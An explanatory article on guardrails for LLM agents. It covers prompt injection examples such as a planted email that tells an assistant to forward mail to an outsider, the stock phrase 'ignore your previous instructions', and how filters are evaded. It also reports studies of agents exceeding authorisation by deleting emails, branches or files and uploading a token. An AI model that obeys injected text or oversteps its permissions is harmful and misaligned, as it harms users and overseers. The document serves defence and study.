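# Guardrail systems for LLM agents: layered filters, memory across a conversation, and taint tracking of untrusted input

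## What is a guardrail around an AI agent, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. A person gives it a task, the model picks an action such as searching a mailbox, and the software around the model carries out that action and returns the result. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can allow, block or change what the agent reads, what it is about to do, or what it tells the user. Developers add guardrails because models make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them. Either problem produces bad text in a chatbot, but an agent with access to email, files or a bank account can also delete a folder or pay a stranger.

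### The agent loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes four main parts of an agent: one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and the environment the tools reach. Some tools only retrieve information, for instance by searching the web or reading a file. Others change something, by writing a file, running a command or sending an email.

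A simple case needs both kinds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the inbox comes from an attacker. It contains a sentence telling the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The run goes like this:

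1. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model produces text. The structure of that text shows the program whether it is a final answer or a tool call, meaning a request that the program run a certain function with certain arguments. Here the model requests a mailbox search for "Project X".
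3. The program runs the search and appends the result to the conversation. The attacker's sentence now sits in the prompt, a little below the user's request.
4. The program sends the whole conversation, now longer, back to the model. If all goes well, the model requests an email to the manager with the summary in it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call in it. That message goes to the user.

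OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). One turn, from the user's message to the reply, can contain hundreds of tool calls. Most of what matters happens between the message, typically one sentence, and the reply, typically one paragraph.

To send an email, the model has to output a request, which the application is responsible for executing or refusing, as Costa and colleagues point out. Guardrails on actions depend on the request and its execution being separate steps.

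### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

On each pass through the loop, the program joins the conversation into a single string of text, with labels marking which parts come from the developer, the user, the model and the tools. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than user messages. This makes a model less likely to follow a command in a tool result, but neither the labels nor the training guarantees that it won't.

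Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never interpret the input as an instruction. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for commands. David C therefore expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone can trick into using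 privileges they don't have themselves. He advises developers to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to measure which speaker the model attributes text to. The training passages differed only in their role label, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. In one model, text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label scored 87.6% as user text, whereas a model that went by the label would have scored near zero. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

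Developers can mark untrusted passages with delimiters or warnings. These help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Rules in the developer's standing instructions have the same weakness, because a line such as "never email people outside the company" is text in the same stream as the attacker's text.

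Models have nonetheless become much harder to redirect. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 (2026), reported by The Decoder, attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This leaves a guardrail fewer attacks to catch. It does not refute the NCSC's point, because a low failure rate on test attacks is not a boundary. Anyone can send mail to an inbox, and an attacker can make a sixteenth attempt with almost no effort.

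### Three threats

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model give help that its rules forbid, for example by asking the email assistant to write a convincing fraud message. The hostile text is in the conversation from the start, and the user wants the bad result.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the assistant, but plants text where the assistant will read it. The user is innocent and usually the victim. The Project X email is an attack of this kind, and such emails exist outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda. Each message carried an ordinary lure for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the assistant that summarises the inbox, which could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. In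 another case from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a false item changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Kim and colleagues also consider an attacker who has already tampered with the model or its memory. They call this the strongest assumption and say the attack is less practical.

The remaining threat involves no attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a woman who asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails, even though she had asked only for suggestions. Nothing important is lost.

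To find out how common this is, they built 286 tasks from documented real cases and ran each one with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. Agents took an action outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6%. In matched comparisons, ordinary pressures in the task led to more overreach than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%). This doesn't establish which is more dangerous, because the injections were written in advance and a real attacker can adjust the wording after each failure. But it does show that a system built only to catch attackers would miss a large share of unauthorised actions.

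Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates under harder conditions. Each of their 648 tasks offered a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. One agent, asked only to draft a follow-up email, went through private customer records and searched a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable of the 13 models took some unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. Because every task contained a temptation, these figures do not estimate everyday behaviour. Still, the agents could usually have avoided such steps, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without taking one. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 benchmark, found the same behaviour in programming tools, where three of four coding agents destroyed an old configuration file during a harmless task.

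These threats show up in different places. A jailbreak appears in the user's messages, and an injection appears in a tool's output. Overreach may involve no suspicious text, only an action that does not fit the request.

### Where a check can sit

The loop has four natural places for a check, and the guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, support all four. In the Project X example, the checks would work as follows.

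- On user input, the check reads the request before the model does. It could catch a jailbreak. Here it finds an ordinary request for a summary and lets it through.
- On tool results, the check reads the emails before they enter the prompt. This is the first chance to catch the attacker's sentence, provided that the check recognises it.
- On proposed actions, the check reads the name and arguments of a tool call before the program runs it. An email to an unknown outside address is visible here whatever led the model to request it.
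- On the final output, the check reads the reply to the user. It could catch a false "urgent" notice in a summary. It could not recall an email that the agent had already sent.

Microsoft lets developers screen for risks including "user prompt attacks", "indirect attacks" and "task adherence", which correspond fairly well to the three threats. The two checks on tools are still in preview, and developers have to switch them on. If an agent's guardrail covers only input and output, its tool calls run unchecked, even if the underlying model has a strict guardrail.

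The Agent Control Specification, an open format from Microsoft, divides the checks more finely. It defines eight points, adding checks before and after each call to the model and at the start and end of a run. The possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses a similar set for a checker that sits between an agent and its tools. If the checker fails, the action goes to review instead of running.

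Microsoft gives the example of an email agent with a rule, written in ordinary code, that blocks any message to an outside recipient. In the Project X case, this rule would stop the theft even if nobody recognised the attack. But it would still let a corrupted summary go to the manager, who is inside the company, and it would block a user who wanted to write to a client. No single check covers everything, so developers combine them. Meta's LlamaFirewall joins several filters into one system. Other designs attach taint labels, which record which data came from an untrusted source, and check these labels before an action runs.

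### How to measure a guardrail

Some measures describe a filter alone, and others describe the whole agent with the filter in place. Suppose a tester runs the email assistant 100 times, and it reads ten emails each time. In 20 runs, one of the ten emails carries an attack, and the other 80 runs are clean, so 20 of the 1,000 emails are hostile and 980 are harmless. A filter on tool results withholds any email it flags.

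| Measure | Meaning | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hostile emails that the filter flags | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless emails that the filter flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal | 8 of 20 (40%) without the filter, 1 of 20 (5%) with it |
| Utility | Share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes | 72 of 80 clean runs (90%) without the filter, 56 of 80 (70%) with it |

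The filter missed two hostile emails, but only one attack succeeded, because the model ignored the other. Recall alone therefore does not give the attack success rate.

Most of the filter's alarms were false, even though its false-positive rate was only about 5%. Of the 67 emails it flagged, 49 were harmless, and the proportion would be higher in a real inbox, where attacks are rarer. False alarms also accumulate within a task. If they occur independently, the chance that a clean run of ten emails loses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is about 32 of the 80 clean runs, and a summary with a missing email may well be wrong.

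Researchers usually report the measures for the whole agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 attack cases, defines widely used versions of them. As NIST, the US standards agency, describes it, each test gives the agent a legitimate task during which it encounters data containing an attack, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. *AgentDojo* measures utility once with no attack present and once under attack, when the agent must finish the user's task with no harmful side effects. A guardrail that stops every attack by aborting the run scores poorly on the second measure, because the manager never gets the summary.

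Filtering out attacks can also make an agent much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of a filter called PIGuard around the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from less than 10% to 0.0%, but it also cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of almost two-fifths. When the benchmark generated new attacks, 8.2% of them succeeded despite the filter.

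## How do several filters work together as one firewall?

The first guardrails protected chatbots, where the only thing to inspect was the text passing between a user and a model. In October 2023, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues published NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for "programmable rails", which are rules that a developer writes, for instance to keep a chatbot away from certain topics. Newer papers on safety layers for agents, such as *AgentWall* (2026), still cite it. Two months later Meta released Llama Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, retrained to spot toxic content in the input or output of another model. The programmer Simon Willison described it at the time as an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service, but complained that Meta's launch material mentioned prompt injection only once and defined it wrongly.

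Llama Guard still works in much the same way, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*. The model receives a prompt, optionally the reply, and a list of 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that apply.

This is a poor fit for the Project X email, because the attacker's sentence is an ordinary request from the wrong person and contains nothing violent or hateful. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark in which the attacker tampers with the descriptions of an agent's tools, tested filters based on Llama Guard. They reduced the attack success rate by only 15.3% for GPT-4o, and the rate rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that the filter's own instructions interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse. Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies* describes a more basic obstacle. Llama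 Guard 3 accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, so passing it a tool result in its proper role produces an error.

### The parts of LlamaFirewall

Meta released an open-source guardrail system for agents in April 2025 and uses it in production. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe it as a "final layer of defense" behind the protections from the model's training.

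LlamaFirewall itself mostly routes messages to scanners. The developer decides which scanners inspect which kinds of message, so user messages might go to one scanner and the agent's messages to another. Each scan returns a decision (allow or block), a reason and a score. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall* package notes, a question about the weather in New York scores 0.0 and a crude injection scores 0.95.

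PromptGuard 2, the cheap scanner, reads user messages and untrusted content such as web pages or emails before the agent's model does. It is a classifier with 86 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, and it outputs only a label, "benign" or "malicious". According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a classification takes 92.4 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 19.3 milliseconds with a smaller version that has 22 million parameters. The cloud provider Groq lists the smaller version at $0.03 per million tokens in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, so screening ten emails of 500 tokens each costs less than a fiftieth of a cent.

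The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, or under 400 English words. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

PromptGuard 2 flags a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The previous version had another label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Such a label would be hard to apply because PromptGuard 2 receives only the text, with no record of who wrote it or what the user asked for. "Forward the top message to this address" is a fine instruction when the user writes it but an attack when it arrives in an email. PromptGuard 2 would probably catch the Project X email if the attacker had opened with "ignore your previous instructions",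 but it might miss a politely worded request.

AlignmentCheck covers part of that gap. It reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting), tool calls and output. A large language model, Llama 4 Maverick in Meta's tests, compares these with the objective in the user's first message, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. If the agent has drifted from that objective, LlamaFirewall stops the generation. In the Project X run, AlignmentCheck would compare the user's request to send a summary to a manager with the agent's plan to write to an outside address, so it could detect the mismatch without recognising the attacker's sentence as an attack.

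OpenAI has built a similar check, the *Prompt Injection Detection* guardrail, which has a model compare tool calls and tool results with the user's request. It triggers when the model's confidence passes a threshold that the developer sets. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather and the agent calls a function to wire money.

Each *AlignmentCheck* scan requires a call to a large model, and the calls get longer as the run continues. According to Meta's page, the scanner reasons over the entire execution trace, which is everything that has happened in the run so far. If it runs at every step, and each step adds k tokens, then after n steps it has read k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. For 100 steps of 500 tokens, that is about 2.5 million tokens, or fifty times the length of the trace. Reusing stored computation for the unchanged part of the trace can reduce the computation per call, but not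 the number of calls.

AlignmentCheck also has little to audit beyond the tool calls when an agent writes out little of its reasoning, as Vaughan (2026) points out in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*. It would not reliably notice an attack that leaves the agent on task. If a hostile email corrupts the content of the summary, the agent still searches the mailbox, writes a summary and sends it to the manager, as the user asked. The checker is also a language model, and the trace it reads may contain the attacker's text, so it has some of the weakness it guards against. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

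CodeShield looks for insecure code, a risk that the email assistant hardly has. It checks the code an agent writes before anyone runs or commits it, using static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. Its rules cover eight programming languages and, according to Meta's *CodeShield* page, more than 50 standard types of weakness, such as building a database query out of unchecked user input. It blocks insecure code until the agent has fixed it. It can't detect weaknesses that its rules don't cover. It may also allow code that is secure but unwanted, such as a script that uploads the user's files to a stranger.

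The developer adds the remaining scanners. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* page describes two kinds, regular expressions and short prompts to a language model. A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, such as "sixteen digits in groups of four" for a payment card number. It takes very little compute to run on inputs, plans and outputs, but it will miss the same number written out in words. A prompt-based scanner can catch that, but it needs another model call.

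### What the filters achieved together

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with each of ten language models as the agent. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 43% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 16% |
| PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 1.75% | 10% |

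Vaughan gives the rates for the separate filters and credits the 1.75% rate to all three scanners, but Chennabasappa and colleagues obtained it with only PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck. The agents' utility fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, so they finished about a tenth fewer tasks with the guardrail than without it.

In a separate test on a labelled set of insecure code, CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. That means 96 of every 100 snippets it flagged were insecure, and it missed 21 of every 100 insecure snippets.

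The figure for PromptGuard 2 depends on how strictly the developer sets it. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports that only 3.3% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with PromptGuard 2, less than half of the 7.5% in the table. The likely explanation is in the model card, which states that PromptGuard 2 prevents 81.2% of attacks when the developer accepts a 3% loss of utility, and 17.6% × (1 − 0.812) is 3.3%. The classifier outputs a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as malicious. Lowering that threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work, so an attack success rate means little unless the loss of utility is reported with it.

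All these results come from 2025, and models have changed a good deal since. An unguarded agent that completes fewer than half of its tasks is weak by current standards, for instance compared with DeepSeek-v4-Pro in the *AutoDojo* test. A 90% reduction may not carry over to a stronger model, because the attacks that still work on that model are the ones its training did not stop, and these may well be harder for a filter to stop too.

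Later tests of the components are less favourable than Meta's own. Meta measured 97.5% recall for PromptGuard 2 at a 1% false-positive rate on a private set of direct jailbreaks. Promptfoo summarises later research in which detection rates for PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 fell as low as 7–37% on indirect injections and attacks through tools. These are different tasks, so both results can be right, but the low figures matter more for an agent because hostile text usually arrives through a tool. Promptfoo's summary covers only the classifiers on their own. A full LlamaFirewall, with AlignmentCheck behind PromptGuard 2, should do better, though it is hard to predict how much better from results for the separate parts.

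### Why two filters stop less than their product

The case for layering is that a second filter catches what the first one misses. If the two miss attacks independently of each other, the arithmetic is simple multiplication. PromptGuard 2 leaves 43% of the successful attacks and AlignmentCheck leaves 16%, so together they should leave

17.6% × 0.43 × 0.16 ≈ 1.2%.

The measured rate was 1.75%, about 40% higher. If AlignmentCheck had already caught everything that PromptGuard 2 could catch, the rate would have stayed at 2.9%. PromptGuard 2 stops 57% of the attacks that would succeed against an unguarded agent but only about 40% of those that get past AlignmentCheck, so the two filters miss some of the same attacks.

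The gap is not very solid because it rests on few successful attacks. For a single model, 1.75% of AgentDojo's 629 attack cases is 11, and 1.2% is about 8. Even if all ten models faced every case, the comparison would be between roughly 110 successes and about 78, and the repeated cases would not be independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each of two filters when both judge the same input. The share that gets past both is

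p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. With ρ = 0 the second term disappears and only the product is left. A positive ρ means that an attack which gets past one filter is more likely than average to get past the other. Putting in Meta's figures (p₁ = 0.43, p₂ = 0.16, and 0.10 for the share that passes both) gives a ρ of about 0.16. That is a modest correlation, yet it makes the remaining risk 40% larger than the simple product, because the product is so small to begin with.

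Filters that work differently can still miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, and attacked them with jailbreaks. They first ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguard. The two runs succeeded on largely the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They then attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. No pair of safeguards showed a correlation measurably higher than 0.62. Most of the agreement between safeguards (71% by one estimate) arose because the model complies easily with some requests and hardly ever with others. The same could be true of LlamaFirewall, since a few AgentDojo attacks may be hard for any filter to catch.

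The study also shows that some layers contribute little. With no safeguard, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. A single guard model with 8 billion parameters lowered that to 3%. Of the other six safeguards, the best lowered it only to 65%, and the other five had no effect distinguishable from chance. All seven together lowered it to 2%, which is too close to the guard model's 3% to count as an improvement.

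With the guard model removed, the researchers could measure the effect of stacking itself. Counting the requests that got past every one of the six remaining safeguards in separate tests suggested that 47% of attacks would succeed against the six together, but 57% did. The actual gain from stacking was less than half of what a developer would have calculated from the separate tests. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

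These were jailbreaks against small, old models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the filters would protect a current agent. But the number of layers is still a poor guide to how much they stop, and the only way to find out is to attack them all together. How well a layer works also depends on the attack. One of the seven, a filter that looks for improbable strings of text, blocked every prompt from one family of attacks and none from another.

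### False alarms add up

LlamaFirewall works by veto: if any scanner says block, the message or action does not go through. Every added scanner can therefore only increase the number of harmless items that the system stops. If the false alarms are independent and the individual false-positive rates are f₁, f₂ and so on, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

Meta tuned PromptGuard 2 to a false positive rate of 1%. AlignmentCheck detected 83% of the attacks in a private dataset with a false positive rate of 2.5%. If their errors are independent, the two filters together would flag about 3.5% of harmless items (1 − 0.99 × 0.975). If that rate holds independently at every step, a ten-step run with no attack has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

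The 512-token window also adds false alarms within a single layer. A 5,000-token document is split into ten segments and passes only if all ten do. If PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 1% of segments, it alone would flag almost 10% of such documents by mistake. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a complete layered defence flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly those with language resembling instructions, such as technical documentation. An agent that reads mainly manuals would therefore get false alarms at a much higher rate than this average.

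Overlap between filters reduces the total number of false alarms, although it hurts when the filters miss the same attacks. Two filters that each wrongly flag one manual block two harmless documents, or only one if they flag the same manual. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards in their stack separately on a set of harmless prompts, and 60% of the prompts were wrongly refused by at least one. Independent false alarms would have produced 81%, so the overlap was considerable.

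Then they ran the assembled stack on the same 100 prompts, and it refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the seven safeguards change what the model receives. One adds a cautious instruction, and the other queries the model on altered copies of the prompt. Together, these changes caused refusals that neither had caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts in a second set, made up of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. Few real systems would be this bad, and the model refused 8% of the first set even with no safeguard. But the developer of a layered firewall has to measure both its false-positive rate and its attack success rate on the finished system.

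### Running the checks in order, at once, or only when needed

Scanners can run one after another or at the same time. In sequence, their delays add up, but if an early scanner blocks a request, the later ones don't have to run. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system of four gates, all run by the same model with 8 billion parameters. Each turn takes three or four model calls, or fewer if an early gate stops it. But most requests are harmless and have to pass every gate, so early blocking doesn't reduce the number of calls they need.

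When scanners run in parallel, the delay is that of the slowest one, but the total computation is always the sum of all of them. If AlignmentCheck takes two seconds, running PromptGuard 2 alongside it instead of before it saves less than a tenth of a second. Running checks in parallel saves more time when they take about equally long. Cloudflare, whose firewall for AI applications runs Llama Guard, reports in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that an asynchronous design lets it add detection models without noticeable delay. Some checks in an agent still have to run in order. AlignmentCheck cannot judge a tool call before the agent has proposed it, and the agent proposes it only after reading the email that PromptGuard 2 has to scan.

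A cascade reduces the compute spent on harmless traffic by checking every item with a light filter and passing only suspicious items to a heavier one. *Building Model Armor*, a software developer's blog post on indepth.dev, describes a typical arrangement: pattern matching on every request, then a classifier, then a language model for the cases that the classifier cannot settle. If the first filter uses c₁ compute per item, the second uses c₂, and the first escalates a share e of all items, the average compute per item is c₁ + e × c₂.

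CodeShield is internally a cascade. It runs a quick pattern scan first, and a fuller analysis only if the scan finds something alarming. In Meta's production systems, more than 98% of traffic never needs the fuller analysis, and about 99% of requests finish within 70 milliseconds. Meta reports that 90% of the rest finish within 450 milliseconds.

In the simplest cascade, the system blocks an item only if both filters flag it, whereas with a veto one flag is enough. Suppose that a gate requiring little computation flags 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless items, and that AlignmentCheck then checks only the flagged items, catching 83% of attacks and wrongly flagging 2.5% of harmless items, as before. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.9 × 0.83, or 75%, of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1 × 0.025, or 0.25%, of harmless items. Compared with running AlignmentCheck on everything,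 this cuts false alarms by nine-tenths and avoids most of the computation. However, detection falls from 83% to 75% because AlignmentCheck never checks the 10% of attacks that the gate misses.

The gate should flag inputs readily, because a false alarm only triggers one extra model call, while an attack it misses is not checked again. PromptGuard 2 is tuned to a false-positive rate of 1%, which suits a filter that blocks inputs on its own. A developer using it as a gate would do better to lower its threshold so that it flags far more.

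A gate that calls the other filters too rarely can effectively disable them without anyone noticing. *Who Guards the Guard?* (Quincozes, Souza and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a Brazilian security symposium, compared fixed rules, a language model that cleans tool inputs and outputs, and a cascade in which a router calls the language model only when certain patterns match. In 228 runs on the 19 attacks available during development, the cascade let nothing through. The researchers then froze the design and wrote 42 new attacks. The cascade failed against 54.76% of them, the same share as the rules alone. In 744 runs, which included harmless cases, the router never called the language model.

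When the language model ran on every case without the rules, 50.6% of attacks still succeeded, and it damaged some of the harmless content. The test was small, and the language models doing the cleaning were modest. Still, a developer could run such a cascade for months, mistakenly believing that two layers were protecting the agent. Quincozes and colleagues recommend logging, for every decision, which layer inspected the item.

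### What happens when a check objects, or breaks

A firewall also needs a rule for what happens after a filter flags a problem. That rule determines how much a false alarm disrupts the agent's work, and it already varies across the parts of LlamaFirewall. If CodeShield flags a problem, the agent rewrites a few lines and continues, whereas a flag from AlignmentCheck stops the run. A developer can therefore set a much stricter threshold for CodeShield than for AlignmentCheck.

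Vaughan describes how Codex can run one developer script before each tool call and another after it. The first can allow the call, deny it and tell the model why, or rewrite its arguments. The second can add a warning to the conversation. For developers who care about speed, Vaughan suggests using PromptGuard 2 to block calls beforehand, and AlignmentCheck and CodeShield only to add warnings afterwards.

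Warning the agent after it acts is reasonable for code in a sandbox, since the agent can still correct a file it has just written. It would be a mistake for an email assistant, because by the time AlignmentCheck warns that the agent wrote to a stranger, the email has already been sent. The model also may not act on the warning, which is only more text in the prompt.

Asking a person avoids both the lost task and the lost email, but it takes up their attention. At a false-positive rate of 3.5% per step, an agent that makes 200 tool calls would interrupt its user unnecessarily about seven times. Few people would examine the seventh request as carefully as the first. It makes sense to ask only before irreversible actions, and to let the agent retry or continue with a warning in other cases.

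Finally, a check can break. A model-based filter may time out, hit a usage limit or return output the program cannot parse. In the test by Quincozes and colleagues, the language model failed to give a valid answer in 33 of 744 runs, or 4.4%. Their system was fail-open, meaning it passed the original text along whenever the filter broke. Attacks succeeded in 47.1% of the runs where the filter gave a valid answer, and including the failures raised the rate to 50.6%. A fail-closed system would have blocked the failed runs, but it would also have stopped some harmless ones. *AgentTrust*'s rule of sending such cases to review is a compromise if someone is available to review them.

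## How are an agent's tool calls and their results checked?

The scanners in LlamaFirewall return a verdict on a whole message or action, but a check on tool traffic can also edit the content. If one sentence of an email is hostile, the check can delete that sentence and give the agent the rest, so a false alarm removes one sentence instead of the whole email. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) places one editing filter before the tool and another after it, and compares this setup with other defences.

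### One filter before the tool and one after it

The filter before the tool, called the Minimizer, cuts data that the tool doesn't need out of the arguments of a call. The filter after it, the Sanitizer, cuts instructions out of the result. Each is a general-purpose language model with a fixed prompt, so a developer can put them around an existing agent without retraining anything. The loop runs like this:

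1. The agent proposes a tool call with certain arguments.
2. The Minimizer reads the user's original request, the description of the tool and the proposed arguments. It returns a reduced set of arguments, without personal or confidential data that the call can do without.
3. The program runs the tool with the reduced arguments.
4. The Sanitizer reads the user's request and the tool's result. It returns a copy of the result without any instruction that has nothing to do with the request. Its prompt tells it to leave personal data in place.
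5. The agent receives only this copy, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

In the Project X example, the agent first searches the mailbox. The only argument is the search term, so the Minimizer has nothing to cut. The Sanitizer then checks the emails, including the attacker's. Unlike PromptGuard 2, it has access to the user's request to send the manager a summary, so it can remove even a politely worded request to forward the top message elsewhere.

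The Minimizer cannot block a call. It returns arguments, and the program runs the tool with them. If the Sanitizer missed the hostile sentence and the agent tried to forward a message to the attacker, the Minimizer could remove the message's contents, but an email would still go to the attacker's address.

The design simplifies an earlier one from *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), in which Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues used three firewalls for agents in longer conversations. One converts incoming data into a task-specific format, another reduces the user data the agent works with, and a trajectory firewall inspects the agent's intermediate steps. A fixed format is stricter than deletion, since a form with fields for a price and a departure time has no field for a command. But somebody has to write the format and the policies for each kind of task, and Bhagwatkar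 and colleagues wanted to do without them.

### Why two filters did worse than one

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the results were as follows.

| Defence | Utility with no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The Minimizer mainly stopped attacks that tried to extract personal data. It should help less against attacks that aim for an action requiring no extra data. Results from a second set of attacks on the same benchmark fit this expectation. The Minimizer cut the success rate from 61% to 15% on tasks in the chat program Slack, but only from 38% to 22% on banking tasks. A fraudulent transfer needs little more than an account number and an amount, so the Minimizer would have nothing to remove.

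The Sanitizer stopped every attack in the main test. It also raised utility under attack, the share of user tasks the agent completed, from 50% to 69%, because the agent could finish the task once the injected instructions were removed. A conventional injection detector in the same comparison reduced the attack success rate to 8%, but the agent completed only 41% of tasks with no attack present. CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from, also stopped every attack, with a utility of 54%.

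The rate was already zero with the Sanitizer alone, so adding the Minimizer could not lower it. But the Minimizer could still disrupt harmless tasks, because every tool call passes through it and it sometimes removes something the tool needs. For instance, when the assistant sends the Project X summary, the Minimizer might cut a client's name that the manager has to see.

The utility losses from the Minimizer and the Sanitizer roughly multiply. The agent's utility is 83% with neither, 70% with the Minimizer alone and 74% with the Sanitizer alone, so the Minimizer preserves 84% of the original utility and the Sanitizer 89%. If the two cause failures independently, utility with both should be 83% × 0.84 × 0.89, or about 62%. The measured figure is 58%, but the gap may not be real. The paper's appendix gives the Sanitizer's utility as 68%, not 74%, for what appears to be the same test, which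 would lower the predicted figure to 57%. The Sanitizer would then also reduce utility slightly more than the Minimizer when there is no attack.

This test could not show whether the Minimizer stops attacks that get past the Sanitizer, because none did. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who consider the benchmark's attacks too weak, also ran a series of stronger ones on the Slack tasks, ending with attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. These succeeded against the Sanitizer in 30% of cases. They did not report a run of these attacks against both filters, so it is unknown whether the Minimizer would have caught part of that 30%.

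With the Sanitizer on, nine harmless tasks failed in at least two of three clean runs. In seven of them, the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent made its own mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had deleted something the task required. Such deletions are a problem because the agent sees only the edited copy, with no sign that anything is missing. The Sanitizer also has to write out every tool result again, and the defended agent used 2.67 times as many output tokens as an undefended one.

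### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks the same two points, but it is a product with many users, and its checks mostly don't edit anything. It used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, users approved 93% of these requests. Users who tired of approving them could set up a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach on the computer, or switch off the requests. Auto mode is a compromise in which classifiers handle the approvals instead of the user.

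Anthropic built it mainly to stop agents from overreaching. In one incident in the company's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared code server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

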